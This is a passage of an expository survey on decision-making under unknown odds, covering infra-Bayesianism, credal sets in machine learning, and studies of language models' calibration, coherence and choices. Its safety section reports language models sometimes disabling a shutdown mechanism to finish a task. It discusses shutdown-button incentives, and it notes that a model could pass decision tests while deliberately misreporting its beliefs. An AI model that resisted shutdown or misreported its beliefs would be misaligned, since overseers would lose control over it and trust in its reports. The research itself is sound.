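The equation takes the worst case separately for each state and act, which can be too pessimistic. A farmer who reasoned this way might plan for drought in one field and flood in another, although the same season cannot bring both. The agent also doesn't learn. A year at full speed without a breakdown would be good evidence that the chance of a breakdown is nearer 0.1 than 0.5, but the agent would keep using the set its designer gave it.

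### Infra-Bayesianism

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, combines worst-case reasoning with learning. Each hypothesis is a set of environments that share some property. For a world that consists of an endless sequence of bits, one hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is 0. It contains all the probability distributions for which this is true, however the odd-numbered bits behave. A Bayesian who averaged over the set would end up with predictions about the odd bits as well. The infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst within each hypothesis $H_i$ and averages across hypotheses with prior weights $w_i$:

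$$V(\pi) = \sum_i w_i \min_{e \in H_i} E_e[U \mid \pi]$$

If the true environment belongs to one of the sets, the agent can discover the property that environments in that set share and exploit it, without a full description of the world. This works only for hypotheses that experience can provide evidence about. For example, an agent can learn to bet well on a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, but not on one whose bias someone is free to change before every toss.

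Kosoy points out on AXRP that one can also merge the hypotheses into a single large credal set and apply maxmin to it. Updating each member by Bayes' rule would therefore lead to the same reversals that occur with maxmin elsewhere. Infra-Bayesian agents avoid them by also recording, for each probability function, how probable it made the evidence and how much value it assigned to the possibilities the evidence ruled out.

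Ellsberg's urn shows how this works. The agent again wins $100 if the ball is yellow or has a second colour of its choice, plans to choose black, and then hears that the ball is not yellow. If $b$ of the 60 black and yellow balls are black, the values of the two choices, including what yellow would have contributed, are

$$\text{black: } 100 \times \tfrac{b}{90} + 100 \times \tfrac{60-b}{90} \approx 67$$

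$$\text{red: } 100 \times \tfrac{30}{90} + 100 \times \tfrac{60-b}{90} \geq 33$$

Black still has the higher minimum, so the agent keeps to its plan. The drawback, as with resolute choice, is that its choice depends on a prize it can no longer win.

An obvious objection to worst-case reasoning is that a remote danger could rule every choice. Suppose the agent cannot exclude a meteor strike:

| | No meteor | Meteor |
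|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 0 |
| Say goodbye to friends | 4 | 1 |

If a single hypothesis covers both columns, the agent says goodbye, and the objection succeeds. Infra-Bayesians reply that the meteor should be a separate hypothesis. If that hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.05, working is worth 9.5 and saying goodbye is worth 3.85. If a strike made every act equally bad, it would add the same amount to the value of each act and not affect the choice.

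The weight does not have to be exact, because working is better at any weight below 6/7. Still, the reply depends on giving the meteor a probability. The agent's designer has to decide which possibilities get weights and which are grouped inside a hypothesis, and a designer who has no idea how likely a danger is may have no good reason to give it a weight.

### The first experiments

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first working implementation. They began with *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms. When they gave the infra-Bayesian agent only one probability function, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

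Aryal and colleagues then let the chance of a reward change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. In the worst case it falls 0.3 short of the better arm on each pull, while a Bayesian whose prior favours the first arm can fall 0.5 short. But the researchers chose Bayesians that were certain of one extreme combination of chances. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a prior spread evenly over the permitted range would also pull the second arm.

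The most informative test included a trap. One arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treated whether the world was safe or risky as ambiguous, while the Bayesian agents assigned a probability to the world being risky. The table shows results for Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

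| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

So the infra-Bayesian agent does much better than the Bayesian when the Bayesian's prior is badly wrong, no better when the prior is right, and worse in safe worlds because of its caution. A Bayesian could get similar protection from a less extreme prior. The regret figures imply that pulling the trapped arm adds 9.6 to regret on average, and that avoiding the better arm in a safe world adds 0.4. A Bayesian that knew which arm was better would therefore avoid it at any probability of risk above 4%.

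The remaining task was *Newcomb's problem*. The agent can take a closed box alone or also take an open box that holds $1. A predictor puts $10 in the closed box beforehand if it expects the agent to take only that box. Taking only the closed box earns more on average if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the infra-Bayesian agent took only that box. However, the researchers had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the problem contained no ambiguity. The agent succeeded because it compared whole policies, including their effect on the prediction.

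Each of these problems repeats a single step, with no changing states to plan through, and the agent considers only a few hypotheses. Its regret also grows linearly, so its average loss per step does not shrink with experience. In the safe worlds, a regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 pulls of the worse arm. Aryal and colleagues leave continuous states and large sets of hypotheses to future work, so the experiments do not yet show that the method works in a world too complex to model.

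### Credal sets in machine learning

Most machine learning systems output one probability for each possible answer. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, compares three ways to act well when the true probabilities are unknown: calibrate the system's outputs, apply Bayesian inference to its parameters, or use a credal set. Calibration alone does not guarantee useful forecasts. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

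A learning system needs some way of deciding which probability functions belong in its set. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, give each training example a weight according to how closely it resembles the new case. If $\hat{p}$ is the estimate from these examples and $e$ is their total weight, the method keeps every $p$ for which

$$\sum_k \hat{p}(k) \log \frac{\hat{p}(k)}{p(k)} \leq \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{e}$$

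The method discards any $p$ that makes the examples less than $\alpha$ times as probable as the best estimate does. If 8 of 10 very similar patients recovered and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the probability of recovery lies between 0.47 and 0.97. If 80 of 100 recovered, it lies between 0.71 and 0.88. The range narrows as evidence accumulates, so the method avoids belief inertia, but only because somebody has chosen a value for $\alpha$.

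The system then picks the prediction that does best under the least favourable member of the set, counting only large losses. Löhr and colleagues report that this reliably avoided catastrophic decisions and lowered average performance only slightly, both in classification and in tasks where the system learned from rewards.

In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) apply credal sets to language models. They attach five *adapters*, small sets of additional trained weights, to one model. They train all five on the same task data, but with different settings and samples. The lowest and highest probabilities that the adapters give an answer become its lower and upper probabilities. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every rival. Otherwise it presents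 all the answers that no rival beats in this way.

No rival can then be more probable than the chosen answer under any member of the set, but the rule is stricter than that. If one adapter gives A and B probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40, and another gives them 0.36 and 0.32, A is more probable under both, but the system doesn't commit because A's lowest probability (0.36) is less than B's highest (0.40).

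On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer 73–91% of the time, depending on the model and the test, and 89–98% of those answers were correct. When the researchers replaced the supporting information with irrelevant text, the commitment rate fell from 87–92% to 65–71%. On open-ended questions about a passage, replacing the passage lowered the rate from 31–48% to 4–8%. Some of the improvement over a single model comes from having five adapters. Averaging their probabilities, the usual approach, ranked answers nearly as well as the system did and sometimes better.

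The method detects disagreement, which is only a partial sign of ignorance. Adapters that share a base model and training data can make the same mistake, and the range will then be narrow and wrong. Manchingal and colleagues found that their ranges missed the observed accuracy mostly where the system was most confident. The basic rule also does not account for how harmful an error would be. They offer a variant for cases where a wrong answer is $\kappa$ times as bad as a right one is good, in which the system commits to an answer only if the lower probability is at least $\kappa/(1+\kappa)$. For $\kappa = 9$, the lower probability must be at least 0.9.

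### Uncertainty and incomplete preferences as safety measures

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that an AI system will stay under human control only if it is unsure what people want and can represent preferences that leave some options unranked. They start from three principles that other researchers proposed for a robot that assists a person: its only goal is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

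The robot can act at once, do nothing, or propose an act and let the person stop it. Benavoli and colleagues prove that it will always defer to a fully rational person. If the person makes mistakes, it stays under supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty. Suppose the robot is 60% confident that an act is worth 10 to the person and otherwise expects it to be worth −10, and the person judges wrongly 30% of the time:

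$$\text{act at once: } 0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$$

$$\text{defer: } 0.6 \times 0.7 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 10 = 3$$

The robot defers. If it had reduced its beliefs to a single estimate that the act is worth 2, it would have valued deferring at only 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and acted.

An ordinary probability is enough for this result, so the argument doesn't show that the robot needs a credal set. The protection also wears off as the robot learns. In this example, the robot stops deferring once its confidence passes 70%, the person's reliability. That would be sensible if its confidence were well founded, but a Bayesian whose list of hypotheses omits the true one can become almost certain of something false. A robot that had a range of probabilities from 0.5 to 0.9 and followed maxmin would still defer, which is a better argument for credal sets than the theorem.

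Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone forced to choose may choose differently the next time, and the system will treat the inconsistency as a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the system must allow for incomplete preferences, in which some options are incomparable. But someone who is indifferent between the answers would also reverse her choices. Developers could distinguish indifference from incomparability by slightly improving one answer, as in the example of Keynes's walker and the £101 prize. Only the indifferent person would then have a clear preference for the improved answer. Inferring preferences from behaviour also requires other evidence, because a patient who refuses a drug may dislike its side effects or doubt that it works.

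Elliott Thornley proved that, under standard assumptions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. In experiments that Benavoli and colleagues cite, several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, though this doesn't establish that they were maximizing a utility function.

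Thornley has proposed designing agents with no preference between being shut down earlier and later, even if one of these comes with slightly more success at the task. Such an agent has no reason to sacrifice anything to keep its shutdown button from being pressed. Incomplete preferences need not expose it to money pumps, provided it never picks an option worse than one it turned down. But the agent may still prevent shutdown when doing so requires no sacrifice, so its designers need a further rule for choices that its preferences leave open.

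Benavoli and colleagues instead give obedience to a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. This works if the agent knows which acts count as obeying. If it is never certain, it will give up its whole task to make obedience more probable, even by one chance in a trillion.

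## How language models handle probabilities and unknown odds

A language model will give a probability for almost anything when asked. Most models learn to continue text and then to give answers that people approve of, so the number may not express a degree of belief. Researchers test whether a model's probabilities are calibrated, whether they are coherent, and whether its advice follows from them, and these tests are easy to confuse. For example, a model's 30% forecasts of rain are calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they cover, but the model is incoherent if it also gives one of those days an 80% chance of staying dry. If taking an umbrella is better whenever the chance of rain is above 25%, and the model advises leaving it at home, its advice doesn't follow from its 30% forecast. These tests don't show how the model would choose if the odds were unknown.

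### Calibration

Researchers can easily check a model's calibration when it predicts its own success, because they can give it the task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming problems, and separately had them try. Every model solved fewer problems than its estimates implied. More capable models were generally no better calibrated, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose.

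An overconfident model's estimates can still be useful. If the model estimates a 95% chance of success on problems it can solve and 85% on problems it can't, both numbers may be too high, but a user could still tell the problems apart. Most of the models in the study did better than chance at giving higher estimates to the problems they went on to solve.

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models judge their chances of success better as they work through a long task. They gave ten models 499 software faults to repair and asked for a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models that reasoned at length before answering were no better at judging their chances than the others.

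The newest models in this study, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so its figures may not apply to current models. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven newer models on invented problems with exact answers. It measured errors in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for a probability near 50%. The average error was 0.09 when the problem stated every number, but 0.69, or about 17 points near 50%, when it used words such as "usually" instead. Part of that larger error comes from translating the words into numbers, which also varies from person to person. The test measures accuracy on small, closed problems, so it provides little evidence about calibration on real-world questions.

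### Coherence

A coherence test compares a model's answers with one another, so it can be run without knowing the right answer. Potash's test uses the *law of total probability*. Under this law, the probability of an event must be the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely the cases are, as with the chance of selling the cloth seen by candlelight.

In one type of problem, several newspapers with different track records report on whether a factory will close. The model must give the probability that the factory will close, the probability that a certain newspaper is careful or careless, and the probability of closure in each case. Each question goes into a separate conversation, so the model cannot adjust one answer to fit another.

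Another type of problem led to a clear case of incoherence. A laboratory had recorded how well 300 batteries from two production lines held their charge. Its technicians had chosen which batteries to charge slowly.

| Production line | All batteries | Charged slowly | Of these, kept their capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 162 | 139 | 110 |
| Newer | 138 | 57 | 22 |

The main question was how likely a battery picked at random from all 300 would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. DeepSeek V4-Pro correctly gave probabilities of 0.54 and 0.46 for the two lines, and also gave the right chance of success for slow charging on each line. Together, these answers imply

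$$0.54 \times \tfrac{110}{139} + 0.46 \times \tfrac{22}{57} \approx 0.605$$

But when asked directly, the model gave 0.6735, which is 132/196, the success rate among the batteries that the technicians charged slowly. Most of those came from the older line, whose batteries did better with slow charging, so 0.6735 was the answer to a different question. If the model traded tickets at its own prices, a bookmaker could make a sure profit of about 0.07 per ticket.

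The models rarely made such mistakes on problems that gave all the counts. They did worse when they had to infer something from the records, such as whether a source was careful. For these problems, the table gives the average gap, in log-odds, between the direct answer and the answer implied by the parts.

| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists when reworded | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
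| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The least coherent model had a gap about 4.5 times as large as the most coherent one. The two most coherent models had average gaps of less than 2 percentage points. To separate inconsistent judgements from unstable ones, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them, while Gemini's tended to persist. DeepSeek's persistent gap is higher than its average gap because the persistent figure gives extra weight to large gaps. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only 83 comparisons per model. Claude Opus's persistent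 gap, for example, could be anywhere from 0 to 0.14.

Longer reasoning didn't make a model more coherent. DeepSeek used about 40 times as much reasoning per answer as GPT-6.1 Sol but had a larger gap. The gap also didn't change systematically when different wordings of the same question led a model to reason for longer or shorter.

A large gap is a useful warning sign. Where the gap exceeded 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as where the gap was below 0.1. But the gap doesn't show which answer to trust, since for every model, the answer built from the parts was closer to the truth in fewer than half of the comparisons. A small gap doesn't guarantee accuracy either.

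Some developers now build models specifically to output probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) audited one of these, TypeSafe's Jev, using 160 items to which exactly one of three labels applies, such as whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation would explain. When Jev was asked about the three labels separately, its probabilities added up to an average of 1.14 instead of 1.

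One label in three is correct, so 0.38 is also a calibration error. Checking Jev's answers to the multiple-choice version of the question would not have revealed this error, because those probabilities always add up to 1.

The researchers compared Jev with an ordinary language model, Qwen3.8-27B. They obtained Qwen's probabilities in two ways, by measuring how likely it was to produce "yes" or "no" as its next word and by asking it to write its probabilities down. With the next-word method, the sum of the probabilities for a label and its negation was off from 1 by 0.293 on average. For the label "entailment", the model gave an average of 0.11 to the label and 0.42 to its negation, leaving almost half of the probability unaccounted for. With the written probabilities, the sum was off by 0.122 and tended to be too high instead of too low. It is therefore hard to say which method, if either,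 measures what the model believes.

Jev's remaining errors may partly reflect sensitivity to wording. "Not X" and "either Y or Z" mean the same thing when exactly one of the three labels applies, but Jev's answers to them differed by 0.06 on average.

### Whether actions follow from stated beliefs

A model could state calibrated, coherent probabilities and ignore them when it acts. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ask whether a roughly rational agent that held the stated belief could have made the model's decisions. The agent may have any utilities that depend only on the act and the true state, and it may choose partly at random. Its decisions must still meet two conditions:

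- Once someone knows the stated probability, the decision provides no further information about the truth.
- As the stated probability of an illness rises, the agent shifts towards acts that are better if the patient is ill.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of an illness, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the illness in 40 patients, of whom 20 have it, and clears the other 60, of whom 10 have it. Half of the diagnosed patients are ill, compared with a sixth of the others, although the model gave them all the same probability. Its decisions must have used information that was not reflected in the 30% estimate.

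The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning on four medical tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations so that the model could not base its decision on the number it had stated. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities lacked. Adding the decision to the probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by 15% on average for Llama and 5–6% for the others. Most combinations clearly met the second condition or were borderline, and only Llama on fever clearly failed it.

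A model can fail the first condition without hiding what it knows. For example, if it estimates the risk at 27% for one patient and 33% for another, it may round both to 30% when reporting them but diagnose only the second. Its estimate may also vary from one conversation to the next. Passing both conditions would prove only that some agent with the stated belief could have behaved the same way. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

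They also checked whether the stated probabilities obeyed the law of total probability. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. This fits the theory, since an agent can act faithfully on its stated probabilities even if they contradict one another.

### Accepting contracts

Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each paying a hypothetical $1 for a correct solution and costing $1 for a wrong one. The model could solve half of the problems on average, so accepting every contract would earn nothing. It saw the results of earlier contracts before deciding whether to accept the next one.

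For every model, a cut-off in its stated probability predicted nearly all its decisions. The cut-off could vary with how much the model had earned so far, which expected utility theory allows. The researchers conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the stated probabilities, and that poor results came mainly from overconfidence. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and its profit stayed near zero.

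This is a weaker test of agreement than the medical one, because the model gave its probability and its decision in the same reply. After writing "90%", it could hardly decline without contradicting itself. The method also can't separate the model's beliefs from its preferences. Claude Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much further than its stated confidence, which Barkan and colleagues attribute to risk aversion. But if it accepts only when it states more than 75%, it might be risk-averse, or it might have learned that its 75% really means about 50%. In the umbrella example, too, different combinations of credences and utilities led to the same choices.

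### Training models to decide coherently

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, remove this uncertainty about tastes by telling the model what each mistake costs. In one problem, a student may drop out of a course. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. If the model thinks there is a 20% chance of dropping out, the expected costs are

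$$\text{support: } 0.8 \times 100 = 80 \qquad \text{no support: } 0.2 \times 1{,}000 = 200$$

so it should offer support. The right choice would be the same at any probability above 1/11, or about 0.09.

The researchers tested six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families on 200 such cases, varying the costs and describing them in eight ways, for example as insurance or as a bet. When the models gave only a probability and a decision, a quarter to a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it gave in the same answer. Mentioning the costs also shifted the models' probabilities by roughly 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation, although the evidence about the student was the same.

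They then trained each model on examples that paired its own earlier probability with the decision that followed from it, so the training didn't teach the models which students drop out. Some versions learned to give a short answer and others to write out the calculation. After learning to write out the calculation, the three strongest models got fewer than 2% of their decisions wrong when the costs came in a familiar form. Without training, these models got only 5–8% wrong if they were told to reason step by step.

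The training carried over well to new subjects but less well to new descriptions of the costs. When the training left out a whole class of descriptions, such as bets and trades, the short-answer versions got 16–43% of these decisions wrong. Three of the models that had learned to calculate did worse on such problems than their untrained versions did with step-by-step reasoning. They seem to have learned partly to recognize familiar forms of the problem rather than a general way to weigh costs.

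In another experiment, half of the problems had an irrelevant sentence of the same length in place of at least one of the costs, such as one stating that the support takes about 45 minutes. The correct response to these problems was to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. Before training, the models' short answers correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, only 11–43% of the time. After training, the smallest Gemma model did so 85% of the time and the others between 93% and 99.7%.

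However, training a single model both to spot missing costs and to decide made its decisions worse. Yamin and colleagues therefore split the work between two trained versions of each model. One checks whether the problem is complete and, if it is, passes it to the other, which decides. For five of the six models, this arrangement handled 88–99% of all problems correctly.

Outside the test, waiting also has consequences, since a student gets no support while an adviser waits for a missing cost. The training also makes a model act more consistently on whatever it believes, so an overconfident contractor trained this way would still accept too many contracts.

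### Choosing when the odds are unknown

All these tests require a single number, so a model has to give one whether or not it has good grounds for it, as people had to in de Finetti's betting game. Credal language models can give a range instead. An ordinary model might still treat a well-founded 50% differently from an unfounded one, and offering it a choice between known and unknown odds could show whether it does.

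In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and a bet with unknown odds. They report near-complete ambiguity aversion (a preference for known odds) in models that reason before answering. Their detailed results come from Qwen3-4B, a small model, which strongly preferred the known odds. General caution doesn't explain this preference, because when the same model chose between a sure sum and a gamble with known odds, it switched to the gamble almost as soon as the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure sum.

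Yet a strong preference for known odds here can be consistent with expected utility. An agent that considers each mix of colours as likely as the same mix with the colours swapped gives both bets a 50% chance, so it may choose either. If it usually breaks ties in favour of the known odds, it would appear almost completely averse to unknown odds. To measure the strength of the preference, a researcher could lower the known chance to 45%, then to 40%, and see when the model switches. The researcher would also have to vary the winning colour, as in Ellsberg's version.

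The order of the options matters too. If the known odds always came first, a model that always picked the first option would look completely averse to ambiguity. If the order were random, the same model would pick the known odds half the time and look neutral. Choosing each option half the time is therefore evidence of neutrality only if the model's choices don't depend on the order.

Another difficulty is that Ellsberg's urns appear in textbooks, articles and websites, which make up much of models' training text. A model may repeat the choice people usually make, or the one described as rational in textbooks, without weighing any odds. Rewriting the problem as an unfamiliar story would help, though a capable model might still recognize it.

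Tak and colleagues also found that the preference depended on how they induced an emotion. Telling Qwen3-4B to act sad made it slightly more averse to the unknown odds, but altering its internal activity in a direction associated with sadness made it less averse, especially when the stakes were high. An earlier study they cite found that sadness also reduces ambiguity aversion in people. A single score for a model may therefore describe one prompt and setting better than a lasting attitude.

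The choice closely resembles Ellsberg's two-urn problem, but the results don't show that the model is more averse to unknown odds than people are, because it answered repeatedly about imaginary money and the problem may have been in its training data. The experiments with apes and monkeys are too different for a comparison, because the animals learned from real rewards and the model was given only a description, with no reward.

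Results from a small model may not hold for larger ones. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several older models questions that psychologists had used to study human biases. On questions about beliefs, larger and more advanced models usually gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five. But on questions about preferences, they gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six questions, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2. Larger models might therefore show less ambiguity aversion if it is a mistake about probabilities, but more if it is a preference.

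A measure of how closely a model follows expected utility doesn't settle this either. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proposes a number $\alpha$ for how strongly differences in expected utility affect an agent's choices. The probability of choosing an act $a$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\alpha\,EU(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha\,EU(b)}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$, the agent chooses at random. If one act has an expected utility of 0.6 and another 0.5, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time when $\alpha$ is 10 and 99% when it is 50. Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and urns like Ellsberg's, but warns that it is not a test of ambiguity aversion. The formula assumes that the agent has one probability function, so an agent that always followed maxmin could get a low score on the urns, as if it had been choosing partly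 at random.
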